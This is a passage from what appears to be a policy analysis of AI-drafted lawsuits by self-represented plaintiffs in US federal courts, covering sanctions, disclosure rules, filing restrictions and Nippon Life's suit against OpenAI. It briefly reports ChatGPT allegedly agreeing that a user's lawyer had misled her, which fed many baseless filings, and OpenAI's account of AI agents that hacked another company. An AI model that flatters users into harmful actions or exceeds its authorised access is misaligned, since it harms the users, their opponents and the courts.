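Shah and Levy had no demographic data on the people filing. Cohen-Sasson looked for indirect evidence by comparing the freely drafted complaints that showed strong signs of AI with those that did not.

Apparent first-time filers brought 79.4% of the complaints flagged as AI-written and 70.2% of the others. The odds ratio is 1.64 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.10), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

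A plaintiff counts as a first-time filer if the name hasn't appeared earlier in the sample, which begins in FY2018. The same person may already have sued in state court, over another type of claim, or in a federal case missing from the archive. Both percentages therefore overstate the share of plaintiffs who had never sued before.

The difference between the groups is more reliable. Newer complaints should come from repeat filers more often, because more names have already appeared in the sample by then. The flagged complaints are newer on average, yet a smaller share of them came from repeat filers. This is good evidence that chatbots don't mainly serve habitual litigants. It doesn't measure poverty, because a Google manager suing for the first time counts the same as an unemployed person doing so.

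**Fee waivers.** The share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterward, but the number with waivers grew. Cohen-Sasson's case counts imply that about one in four of the additional self-represented plaintiffs had a waiver.

The share can fall simply because people bring different kinds of cases. Far fewer people now appeal Social Security decisions without a lawyer, and those who do are often poor. The Vermont immigration suits may also have lowered the share. If all of those plaintiffs paid the fee, leaving them out would raise the later share to about 37%.

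A fee waiver shows only that someone asked for one and convinced a judge. The statute sets no income limit, so judges can treat similar applicants differently. Using waivers to measure poverty also misses people who borrow the $405 filing fee and people who earn slightly too much for a waiver but could never pay a lawyer $10,000.

Fee waivers were slightly more common among the flagged complaints (27.3%) than the others (24.4%), but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Both figures are well below the 35.9% for all self-represented plaintiffs, possibly because poorer people use court forms more often or because their complaints are less likely to reach the archive. Either way, the comparison probably underrepresents the people for whom the access argument matters most.

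**Gender.** Cohen-Sasson also used software to infer gender from names, keeping only names it classified with at least 80% confidence. Women made up 19.7% of these plaintiffs in the flagged group and 15.0% in the other, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). With a 70% threshold, the figures were 26.6% and 22.0%. The percentages vary too much with the threshold to be good estimates of how many plaintiffs are women. The gap between the groups was about the same at both thresholds, but it could still be due to chance.

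Some of the newcomers without fee waivers could be middle-income people who can't afford a lawyer, or fairly well-off people whose cases no lawyer would take.

### Reaching a court and getting a remedy

Even if every new plaintiff were poor, filing a lawsuit might not give them access to justice. In *Access to What?*, the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur (2019) argues that people have access to justice when their disputes end in a way that satisfies the law, whether or not a lawyer or a court takes part. A landlord and a tenant who settle a disagreement by following the lease and the housing law have access to justice without seeing a judge. In a paper for a UN expert meeting, Sandefur (2025) again describes access as "the substantive outcome of achieving just resolutions".

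She estimates that Americans face well over 100 million civil justice problems a year. Courts could not handle them all, and she sees no reason they should. Many people never consider the law because they don't think of an unpaid wage or a wrong bill as a legal problem.

Court records may therefore miss much of the benefit of chatbots. If a chatbot helps the man with the credit-report problem write a clear letter, and the bureau removes the debt from his report, he gets what the law entitles him to without filing a lawsuit.

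Sandefur's definition also changes what counts as a good result in court. If the man sues and loses because the bureau investigated properly, the dispute has ended lawfully. If the bureau ignored his letter but wins because his complaint left out a date, he has reached a court without getting justice. A company that pays $3,000 to escape a baseless claim hasn't had a lawful resolution either. Settlement and dismissal rates don't show who was right, so they can't distinguish these cases.

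Levy similarly told Law360 Pulse that more people are getting into court, but that it is unclear whether they are getting more justice in a substantive sense.

Sandefur also separates how much access there is from how equally people share it. Access is equal when every group has the same chance of a lawful resolution. AI could help every group a little and still widen the gap between them. In *Access to A.I. Justice*, Simshaw warns of a two-tiered system in which poor people have to rely on inferior AI help, or in which only expensive law firms can use AI well.

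### The value of being heard

Cohen-Sasson describes the change so far as greater "access to drafting": more people can produce a complaint, but they are no more likely to get a remedy. Cohen-Sasson also argues that filing has value in itself. Someone whose claim a judge has considered and dismissed is in a different position from someone who could never bring it, and research on how people experience legal procedures suggests that they care about taking part as well as winning.

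Sandefur's definition allows for this. For disputes that reach a court, her requirements for a lawful resolution include a neutral decision-maker and a chance for both sides to tell their story and offer evidence.

The value of filing for this reason depends on what happens to the complaint. A plaintiff who answers Judge Braswell's questions at a hearing has had a chance to speak. Many cases end before the defendant answers, and a plaintiff who receives only a short written dismissal may not feel heard. If judges respond to the growing number of complaints by reading each one less carefully, filing could lose much of its value even as more people become able to do it.

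Suing in order to be heard also burdens the person being sued. Donald Sauve's lawsuits may have given him a sense of taking part, but they made his ex-wife a defendant twice in a dispute that the federal court had no power to decide.

### Who is burdening the courts?

In its response, under the heading "Stop Blaming the Poor", Georgetown Law objects to calling self-represented people a burden. It argues that people turned to AI because they had no other choice, and that blaming them distracts from companies that misuse the courts. Jason Tashea probably wrote the response, since it refers to an earlier argument in his newsletter.

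Shah and Levy measure the work that cases create, which is different from blaming the people who file them. But they open with a quotation from the editor of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily closed to submissions after a flood of AI-written stories. He compares the flood to a room of screaming toddlers, in which "we can't hear the people we're trying to listen to." The critic can fairly object that a person with a legal right to sue isn't much like someone mass-producing short stories.

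Georgetown Law's argument applies better to people who can't afford a lawyer than to "the poor", because most of the additional plaintiffs had no fee waiver.

In Gizmodo's article on the study, the writer holds both views. The writer calls the lawsuits "slopsuits", says people suing with AI are changing the legal system for the worse, and accepts that the lawsuits sound like a massive problem. But the writer also calls lawsuits "often the only weapon downtrodden Americans have" when institutions and politicians don't help them, and admits to wanting to see somebody with a chatbot win an enormous case against a powerful opponent.

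Georgetown Law's main example of corporate misuse is debt collection. A company buys hundreds or thousands of unpaid debts in a bundle, often with too little paperwork to prove what each person owes, and sues the debtors. Sandefur wrote in 2019 that most states let the company sue without first showing that it owned the debt. Each debtor had to come to court to contest the claim, and a company can win by default against those who don't.

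AI drafting helps such a company more than it helps a person suing alone in federal court. Many of the company's opponents never respond, so a weak complaint can win, while the federal plaintiff usually faces a lawyer who looks for every weakness. Georgetown Law cites evidence from state courts that companies already use AI in filing. Tashea (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, warns that AI could increase predatory debt suits, whether or not the claims are valid.

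Courts can limit this without restricting AI. In 2014, New York's chief judge ordered debt owners to document the amount claimed when they filed suit, and Sandefur reports that the number of debt suits fell dramatically. The order made weak claims harder to bring without affecting well-documented ones.

### Trials of tools and self-help

The best test of the access argument would be to give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group of people and compare how their disputes ended with the outcomes for people who weren't given it. No published study appears to have done this for people suing in federal court.

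Tashea's review found that researchers have rarely tested whether legal technology improves people's lives. They tend to measure a tool's ease of use, number of visitors or user satisfaction. Many tools help with only one step of a case, so their makers never learn how it ended. There is promising evidence that reminders by postcard, phone or text get more people to come to court. When courts moved hearings online during the pandemic, fewer people defaulted, but those without lawyers found the process harder to navigate.

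Older studies show that people can sometimes do without a lawyer. Sandefur cites one in which people using do-it-yourself divorce kits made fewer errors in their applications than lawyers did. In a randomized trial, people appealing decisions about unemployment benefits won equally often whether or not researchers offered them help from a supervised law student. Some people who weren't offered this help may have found help elsewhere.

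These results differ from those of the Massachusetts eviction trial, in which a lawyer's help made a large difference. An uncontested divorce mostly involves completing forms, and a benefits appeal is much less formal than a federal lawsuit. Self-help should work best in simple procedures like these, so these results are weak evidence that a chatbot is enough for someone facing a motion to dismiss.

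**Eviction notices in Los Angeles.** In 2023, nearly 92% of landlords in Los Angeles eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half of tenants never filed an answer. Researchers are now testing redesigned notices, text reminders and free online access to court documents in a trial. The results should provide better evidence on what helps people respond to a lawsuit.

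Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered the trial of redesigned notices in advance. They planned to run the intervention from April to September 2026 and finish the study by the end of 2027. They will measure how many tenants answer, get a lawyer, lose by default, have their cases dismissed or receive an eviction order. Most earlier studies lack outcomes like these, but the notices are not an AI tool. The Stanford team plans separate tests of AI that refers tenants to legal help and AI that helps court staff catch errors.

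*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of the error-checking tool. In the test, 66 law students checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment. The tool made recommendations and quoted the supporting passages from the filings so that students could verify its work. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate, on average across the requirements, than those who didn't.

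The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the tool might help staff more. It could also protect debtors and tenants who never use a chatbot or come to court. But the trial measured the accuracy of the review, not whether anyone kept their home or avoided paying a debt they didn't owe.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Among the posts that described a clear result, favorable stories outnumbered unfavorable ones by about 20 to 1. The ratio is almost useless as an estimate of the success rate, because people choose what to post and nobody checked the results they reported.

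People reported a favorable outcome in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% of those where the opponent had one. Amr Abouelmagd's success fits this pattern, since his ex-wife also had no lawyer. Opponents with lawyers may have stronger cases, so the gap doesn't measure what a lawyer adds. But it suggests that AI helps most when neither side has a lawyer, which is rare in federal court.

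**Human helpers in Alaska.** Some people without lawyers can get low-cost help from a person instead of a chatbot. Alaska Legal Services trains non-lawyers, called "justice workers", to help people whom the state has denied food benefits. They negotiate with state officials, request hearings and represent clients. The American Scholar's *The Justice Worker* (2025) reports that the organization resolved 3,093 food-benefit cases in 2023, up from 125 the year before. Justice workers closed almost 500 of those cases and recovered $1.43 million, or roughly $2,900 a case.

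Some of these people would have received their benefits anyway, so not all of the money can be credited to the workers. But the program can report how much its clients received, which nobody can do for people who sued with a chatbot. The program also closely follows Sandefur's idea of access. The organization's director learned about the need for justice workers from a 2016 talk by Sandefur.

### Who may lose

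Some people who sue only because AI helped them would have been better off not suing. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* reports that a nonprofit that supports legal technology has seen people treat a chatbot's answers as definitive legal advice, though the answers may be wrong for their state. One Reddit user nearly failed to deliver a lawsuit to the defendant because a chatbot had invented the court's address.

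A person who makes a mistake in a lawsuit can lose more than the filing fee. A final ruling against a plaintiff on the merits normally prevents a second suit over the same events, so a person with a sound claim and a bad complaint can lose the claim for good. In civil rights cases, a judge can also order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees if the suit was frivolous. Nan Zhong said that opposing lawyers threatened to make him pay their fees and that AI helped him push back successfully. A chatbot that encourages everybody to resist such threats will give some people bad advice, and they could owe far more than they hoped to win.

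Defendants who win still have legal bills, which a large company can pay much more easily than a small landlord or a former spouse. Anyone who argues that filing is access to justice has to count the effect on defendants too, since they are as entitled to a lawful resolution as plaintiffs are.

Shah and Levy found no sign that cases filed through mid-2025 were taking longer, but if delays come, they will also affect the people AI was supposed to help. A worker who uses a chatbot to bring a strong claim for unpaid wages would face the same delays as other litigants, probably with less money to live on in the meantime.

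## Rules and liability for filings drafted with AI

Courts hold people who sue without a lawyer responsible if they cite a precedent that a chatbot invented. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every filing to be signed by a lawyer, or by the party personally if they don't have one. According to the rule's text on Justia, anyone who submits a document certifies that it is sound to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Its factual claims must have evidence behind them, or be likely to once the two sides exchange evidence. Its legal arguments must rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

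People who sue without a lawyer are responsible for knowing the law, and a judge may fine them for a bad legal argument. A judge may not fine a represented client for such an argument, because knowing the law is the lawyer's job.

An opponent who wants the judge to penalize the plaintiff must send the plaintiff the request and wait 21 days before giving it to the judge. The plaintiff can withdraw or correct the filing during that time. A judge who acts without such a request doesn't have to offer that chance, and can order the plaintiff to explain himself and then choose a penalty. The penalty must be no more than is needed to deter the plaintiff and people like him from doing the same thing.

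### Fines for people without lawyers

Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, sued an Oklahoma school district, claiming it illegally removed him after he complained about discrimination against female athletes. He later asked the court to punish the district's lawyers, accusing them of knowingly making false claims. The lawyers replied that his own motion cited eight cases that did not exist, did not contain the words he quoted or did not support him. Brownfield admitted using AI and not checking the citations.

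Berman (2026), in *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis*, quotes the magistrate judge's reasoning at length. The judge found that Brownfield had not acted reasonably by an objective standard, because he had made no attempt to check. The judge considered his lack of a lawyer only when setting the penalty, where it counted in his favor along with his honesty, his promise not to use AI in that court again, and a two-month AI course he had taken for $1,800 before the hearing.

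On March 19, 2026, the judge fined Brownfield $500, about the cost of two hours of one defense lawyer's time. The district had asked for $7,000, Bloomberg Law reports. Brownfield asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that people without lawyers deserve more leniency, but the district judge refused.

In April 2026, Judge Virginia Kendall in Chicago imposed a fine ten times as large, $5,000, in *Obi v. Cook County*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) reprints much of her decision. An earlier brief by the plaintiff had contained at least 17 invented cases, quotations and statements, and Kendall had let it pass. The plaintiff's next motion contained 13 more. It also exceeded the court's page limit, with one paragraph of argument that ran for six pages. Kendall wrote that she would normally have overlooked the length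 because the plaintiff had no lawyer, but this time she struck the motion as well as imposing the fine.

Some plaintiffs have little money to pay fines. Michael Jarrus and his mother had fee waivers in a Michigan federal court when Judge F. Kay Behm found three AI-generated misstatements in their brief. She ordered them to disclose what they spent on AI, and Jarrus reported about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Behm reasoned that a person who could spend $240 a year on a chatbot could pay something, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025). She fined them $200 per citation, splitting the $600 total between mother and son. She also warned that if they filed another false citation, they could lose their waivers or the whole case.

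The Jarruses had cited real decisions but misdescribed them. Behm did not accept this as an excuse, because a reader who recognizes a case may assume the description is accurate. A magistrate judge had already warned them about AI, and their written objection to his warning still contained a chatbot's phrase, "Here's the revised Paragraph 2".

A person's record and candor seem to affect the size of a fine more than whether they have a law license. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. She had filed a reply brief drafted largely by AI without verifying it, and had not been forthcoming when the judges asked about it. Her fine was five times what Brownfield paid and half of what Kendall imposed on a layperson.

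State courts also differ in how they penalize people without lawyers for AI mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on them. In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a self-represented married couple to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

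These penalties deter unchecked citations, but not necessarily weak claims. Brownfield was already preparing for trial, a stage most lawsuits never reach, when the judge fined him. Rule 11 also forbids frivolous arguments, but judges usually dismiss a layperson's hopeless complaint rather than penalize the filer.

Plaintiffs can easily meet the duty to check that the cases they cite exist. Hicks notes that CourtListener's free lookup tool takes only one citation at a time, but a plaintiff could check 13 in an evening. The tool would not have helped the Jarruses, who needed to understand what the decisions meant. Fines for misreading a real case are therefore harder on laypeople than fines for citing an invented one. They could discourage careful people with good claims, who have no way to be sure they have read a case correctly.

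### How many decisions involve fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin began his database in April 2025, after noticing how little data existed on AI errors in court. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 decisions from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The most recent breakdown by type of filer comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. It downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 1,492 US entries. Self-represented people accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587.

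The database covers state as well as federal courts, and people without lawyers are much more common in state courts. The 59% figure therefore can't be compared directly with their share of federal non-prisoner civil cases, which is about a fifth. Entries involving lawyers are also growing quickly, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in just over nine months of 2026.

Each entry in Charlotin's table is a case in which a court discussed AI use and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, whether or not it imposed a penalty. For example, the table includes a Tennessee lawsuit against the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, in which a self-represented person cited three invented cases. The outcome and fine columns for that case are blank.

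The chance of ending up in the database is small. Even if all 885 decisions had come from the 41,490 self-represented cases that federal courts received in FY2025, only about one case in 47 would have led to such a decision. A plaintiff who knew this might not worry much about a fine, but most plaintiffs probably don't know the odds.

Robert reports that the number of decisions has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that fabrications are not a major problem, "all things considered".

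Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures for 2026 total 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 decisions in the database date from earlier years. The database listed an estimated 712 at the end of 2025, which suggests he has added more than 200 older decisions since then. Another 86 decisions from the third quarter of 2026 would bring that quarter level with the first. Better models should still reduce invented cases, but they may leave more of the errors that a lookup tool can't catch.

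Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, analyzed the database in 2025 and directed her criticism at the tools. She called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by" the tools, referring to people who depend on free or cheap AI because they can't afford a lawyer (quoted in Willison 2025).

### Disclosing AI use

Courts impose Rule 11 penalties after someone files a bad document. Some courts also require filers to disclose upfront that they used AI. The Northern District of Texas' *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024) require anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under its own heading. The judge can also order the filer to identify the parts that AI wrote. The rule took effect on September 3, 2024.

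Three months later, a judge in the district decided that the disclosure rule applies only to briefs. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that a self-represented plaintiff suing a credit union could not have broken the rule even if AI had written his amended complaint. His contract claim also survived a motion to dismiss. Even in this district, plaintiffs don't have to label the AI-written complaints that researchers have been trying to count.

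The court enforces the rule for briefs. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Judge Ed Kinkeade found that a Dallas lawyer had not disclosed using generative AI in a response to a motion for summary judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) notes that Kinkeade sanctioned the lawyer for this omission, not for fake citations.

A 2025 standing order in the Northern District of Georgia is much stricter. It covers lawyers and self-represented people who use AI "in any capacity" to prepare a document. They must name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have independently confirmed the document's accuracy and its use of "good and applicable law". Even a plaintiff who only asked a chatbot to fix his grammar would have to swear to the quality of his legal argument. The order might lead careful people to avoid using AI, or not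 to file, while careless people might sign without checking.

Other courts have decided against requiring disclosure. New York's state court system has a statewide policy of discouraging such requirements, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region but declined to adopt one, Vaquill AI reports. The Eastern District of Texas warns lawyers and self-represented people in its local rules that AI can get facts and law wrong.

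R Street calls rules about reviewing AI-assisted documents redundant because lawyers already have a duty to file accurate citations. The same argument applies to people without lawyers, since Rule 11 gives them a similar duty. But unlike lawyers, who learn about Rule 11 in law school, they may not hear of it until a judge faults them for breaking it. A notice about AI errors could be useful to them even if it adds nothing to the law.

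Another approach is to regulate citations regardless of what tool the filer used. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Filers can comply without deciding whether a tool such as a spell-checker counts as AI.

There is little evidence that disclosure rules reduce errors. In December 2025, the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of courts' responses to AI had 190 entries requiring disclosure or verification, 479 urging caution and 5 prohibiting AI. Yet Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that fake citations have persisted despite such orders. They might have been even more common without the orders, so their persistence doesn't prove that the orders fail. Nobody seems to have tested the effect by comparing the rate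 of false citations in Northern Texas before and after September 2024, when its rules changed, with the rate in districts that made no change.

A disclosure rule does little to deter people with weak claims, because they can admit to using AI without penalty if their citations are real. People who don't know about the rule can break it by accident, and those without lawyers are the least likely to have read a district's local rules. Disclosure may also hurt honest filers if judges read labeled briefs with more suspicion.

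### Permission to file again

As a stronger remedy against people who keep filing, judges can order them to get permission before starting another case. This authority comes from judges' inherent power to control their dockets and from the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to protect their jurisdiction. The power in the All Writs Act, like the right to sue without a lawyer, dates to the Judiciary Act of 1789.

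The right to sue also limits these orders. Appeals courts generally require the judge to warn the person and let them object, to describe their history of abusive filing, and to restrict no more than that history justifies. A total ban on suing would almost certainly fail on appeal, so these orders usually let the person ask the court for permission to file.

The Northern District of Oklahoma's *General Order 25-12* (2025) concerns Demond Boone, who filed 13 cases without a lawyer between September 15 and October 1, 2025. The court had already dismissed eight because it had no jurisdiction, and the rest appeared to have the same defect. The order sets out the procedure he must follow to submit further cases.

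The same court took longer to deal with August Wakat, who filed six cases in about seven months. Judges dismissed two and sent three back to state court. They warned him twice in July 2025 that they might restrict his filings, according to the Northern District of Oklahoma's *General Order 25-09* (2025). The court's reasons in both matters would apply equally to handwritten complaints.

In December 2025 a federal judge in Ohio declared a man claiming disability benefits a vexatious litigant, dismissed his case, fined him $1,500 and restricted his future filings. The judge gave his AI-fabricated citations and repeated failure to appear as reasons, according to Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025).

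A filing restriction in one district doesn't normally stop a person from suing in another, and a chatbot makes it easy to adapt a complaint for a new court. One judge tried to prevent this with an order against a man whom other courts had already admonished or punished for citing invented cases. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, he needs a chief judge's permission to file a new case in any federal district court in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, or in the state courts of Texas and Mississippi.

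Filing restrictions are the least likely of these measures to discourage a first-time plaintiff, because a judge imposes them on one named person after repeated abuse. Chief Judge Schiltz's order to shred Donald Sauve's further papers is an extreme example. Restrictions also can't do much about the overall rise in filings, since Shah and Levy found that repeat filers explain little of it. And someone at the court has to read each request for permission to file, which a chatbot can write as quickly as a complaint.

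### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

Kim reports that judges are asking which legal rights and duties should apply to a chatbot that does a lawyer's work. A chatbot can't pay a fine or lose a license, so any duty would have to fall on the company that runs it. Nippon Life's suit, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, is among the first to test this.

The allegations concern Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a claim for long-term disability benefits in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release prevented it. She then allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and received a reply that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied on February 13, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

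Nippon Life says that she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case with ChatGPT's help (ABA Journal, *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*). She also brought a second lawsuit. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) reports more than 60 filings across both cases, including one with a fabricated citation.

The insurer claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided Dela Torre's abuse of the courts, and practiced law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

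In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss an insurer's lawsuit over legal advice ChatGPT allegedly gave. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's main argument, that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". It argues that software that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent required for aiding an abuse or interfering with a contract.

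Nippon Life answers that it is suing the company, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. It contends that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also quotes OpenAI's own account of an incident in which AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life considers hard to reconcile with software that only predicts words.

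Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are more compatible than Kalish suggests, because a book of legal forms can help someone write a complaint without containing anything about the dispute. But ChatGPT allegedly read a client's letters from her lawyer and told her that he had misled her. If that is accurate, it did what a bad adviser does, and the comparison with a form book fails on the point that matters most to Nippon Life.

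The claims about interference and abuse still face a serious difficulty because Nippon Life has to connect OpenAI itself to one specific settlement between other parties. OpenAI could train a model to be agreeable without intending that Dela Torre break her contract, and it could use software to scan chats for misuse without anyone at the company knowing what is in them.

The licensing claim has a different weakness. Nippon Life sued under the older of two Illinois laws on the subject, and the newer one seems to fit OpenAI better. As Kalish explains, the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practicing law, while a 1917 statute bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. A ruling for OpenAI on this claim might therefore leave the question open for a later plaintiff who relies on the 1917 statute.

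Nippon Life's case against OpenAI was pending as of October 9, 2026. The judge must first decide whether the allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable. Letting the case continue would not establish that ChatGPT practiced law.

Making AI companies liable could affect nearly everyone without a lawyer. OpenAI can't reliably tell from what a user types whether a claim is sound or hopeless. If helping with the wrong case could cost it millions, its safest response would be to stop drafting court documents for anyone. A narrower rule could deter cases like Dela Torre's with less harm to other people. For example, a company might avoid liability if its chatbot warned users that a signed release usually ends a claim and told them to show it to a lawyer. That warning might not have stopped Dela Torre, who had already asked a lawyer and did not like his answer.

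### State bills on chatbots and legal advice

Around the time of Nippon Life's lawsuit, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Nippon Life sued as the opponent who had to answer the filings, whereas the bill could let someone in Dela Torre's position seek damages for being led into a hopeless case.

The effect of such a law would depend on what it banned. If it banned only impersonating a lawyer, a company could comply by making its chatbot say clearly that it isn't one, and people could still use it to draft complaints. That would mainly protect users who mistake confident prose for professional advice. If the law also covered specific advice about a person's own case, the company might have to refuse the man with the credit-report problem when he asks whether he has a claim. He would then have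 to go back to searching the web, while people who can afford a lawyer would hardly be affected.

Laws on unlicensed practice exempt people who represent themselves, so Dela Torre can draft his own filings. Kalish points out that a friend without a license who gave him the same advice as the chatbot would plainly have broken the law. These laws developed partly to protect clients. In an 1841 case, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent, citing the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Kalish recounts that lawyers later also faced competition from corporations that did legal work. The argument over chatbots likewise involves both protecting clients and protecting lawyers from competition. To judge which deserves more weight, a legislator would need to know how often chatbots harm their users.

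### Can the other side read the conversations?

Defense lawyers who demand a plaintiff's chats with an AI model may find doubts about the case, an earlier version of the facts, or abandoned drafts. Bloomberg Law reports that two federal judges reached different results in February 2026 on whether AI chats are protected from disclosure.

In New York, a man facing securities fraud allegations tried to keep his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude confidential. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them, because Claude is not a lawyer and the man had not used it at his lawyer's direction.

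In Michigan, a woman without a lawyer used ChatGPT in her employment discrimination suit. The judge protected her chats under the work-product doctrine, which shields material that a party or the party's lawyer prepares for a lawsuit.

The rulings can be reconciled because the New York defendant had a lawyer but used a chatbot on his own, while the Michigan plaintiff represented herself. If other judges draw the same distinction, people who represent themselves will have more protection for their chats than clients who consult a chatbot without involving their lawyers. But neither decision binds other courts. The protection covers the plaintiff's thinking about the case but not the underlying facts, and a judge can order a party to hand over some material if the other side badly needs it and can't get the information elsewhere.

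Uploading a lawyer's letters to an AI tool, as Dela Torre allegedly did, could also forfeit the privilege that protects them. A client can lose privilege by sharing confidential legal advice with an outsider, and a court might treat an AI company as an outsider.

If chats with AI were not protected from discovery, people who use a chatbot carefully would have the most to lose. A plaintiff who asks how the defendant will attack his case creates a written list of its weaknesses, which he would not do by asking only for a confident complaint. Disclosure rules make the problem worse, because the defendant's lawyers can learn from the first page of a brief that there are chats to request.

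## Ways to increase the courts' capacity

Penalties may discourage false citations and repeat filers, but most of the new plaintiffs break no rules and don't file repeatedly, and courts still have to decide their cases. When AI-written stories flooded the magazine *Clarkesworld*, it could close submissions or hire more editors, but federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale, as Shah and Levy point out, and only Congress can add judges.

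### More judges

In May 2026 the Federal Bar Association (2026) counted 890 active judgeships in the federal system. Of these, 677 are in the district courts, including four in US territories. Another 179 are on the appeals courts, 25 on two specialized national courts and 9 on the Supreme Court. Thirty-three district seats were vacant, and only 13 of those had a nominee.

Congress last expanded the courts comprehensively in 1990. District court filings grew by 37% from then to the end of FY2025, according to U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress*. Above the Law's *The Federal Judiciary Might Actually Expand* (2024) noted that Congress had created no new judgeships since 2003.

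Congress came close to expanding the courts in 2024 with the JUDGES Act, which would have added 66 district judgeships. According to ABC News' *House passes bill to add 66 new federal judgeships*, the bill spread the seats over more than a decade so that lawmakers would vote without knowing which party's presidents would fill them. The Senate passed it unanimously in August. House Republicans did not hold a vote until Donald Trump had won the election. Most Democrats then opposed the bill, and President Biden vetoed it on December 23.

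The parties have disagreed about the starting date ever since. One House bill, summarized in Congress Docket's *JUDGES Act of 2025* (2025), would begin adding judges in 2025. A rival bill with the same name and number of seats would begin in 2029, after Trump's term. The House Judiciary Committee approved the earlier start 16 to 11, with one Democrat in favor, according to the ABA Journal's *Bill to create 66 new federal judgeships advances*. The Federal Bar Association's *Government Relations Update* (2025) reported that the dispute had stalled work on a bipartisan Senate bill by July 2025. In May 2026 the association reported no news from the House and said that Senator Todd Young was working behind the scenes on a revised version.

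The bill's 66 judgeships would roughly match the growth in self-represented cases so far. District courts received about 365 non-prisoner civil cases per judgeship in FY2025. At that rate, the 19,000 or so self-represented cases added since FY2022 amount to the civil work of 52 judges, if they take as long as other cases. But the bill would add the judges in six batches of about 11, and the increase in self-represented filings in FY2025 alone amounted to the civil work of 27 judges.

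New judgeships also can't keep up with a sudden surge in cases. The Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, reviews each court's needs every two years. It wants 12 more judges for the Central District of California, which has added more self-represented cases than any other district. Vermont is not among the Conference's 11 priority districts, despite its surge of immigration suits. A permanent judgeship would be a poor solution there anyway, since those suits could move to another court next year.

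### Arbel's thermostat

Arbel thinks courts short of judges will protect themselves by changing the law. He compares them to a thermostat because, when the caseload gets too high, judges and legislators make it harder to sue or to win, often without describing it that way.

Arbel gives several examples of such adjustments. Prisoners' lawsuits surged in the early 1990s, and Congress responded by requiring prisoners to exhaust their prison's complaint process before suing. In a case about employer retaliation against workers, the Supreme Court chose the stricter of two tests for proving the employer's motive, partly because it feared frivolous claims. Arbel treats the plausibility standard as another adjustment, meant largely to limit the cost of discovery. He cites research finding that it had little effect on filing except among people without lawyers, who also face more dismissals.

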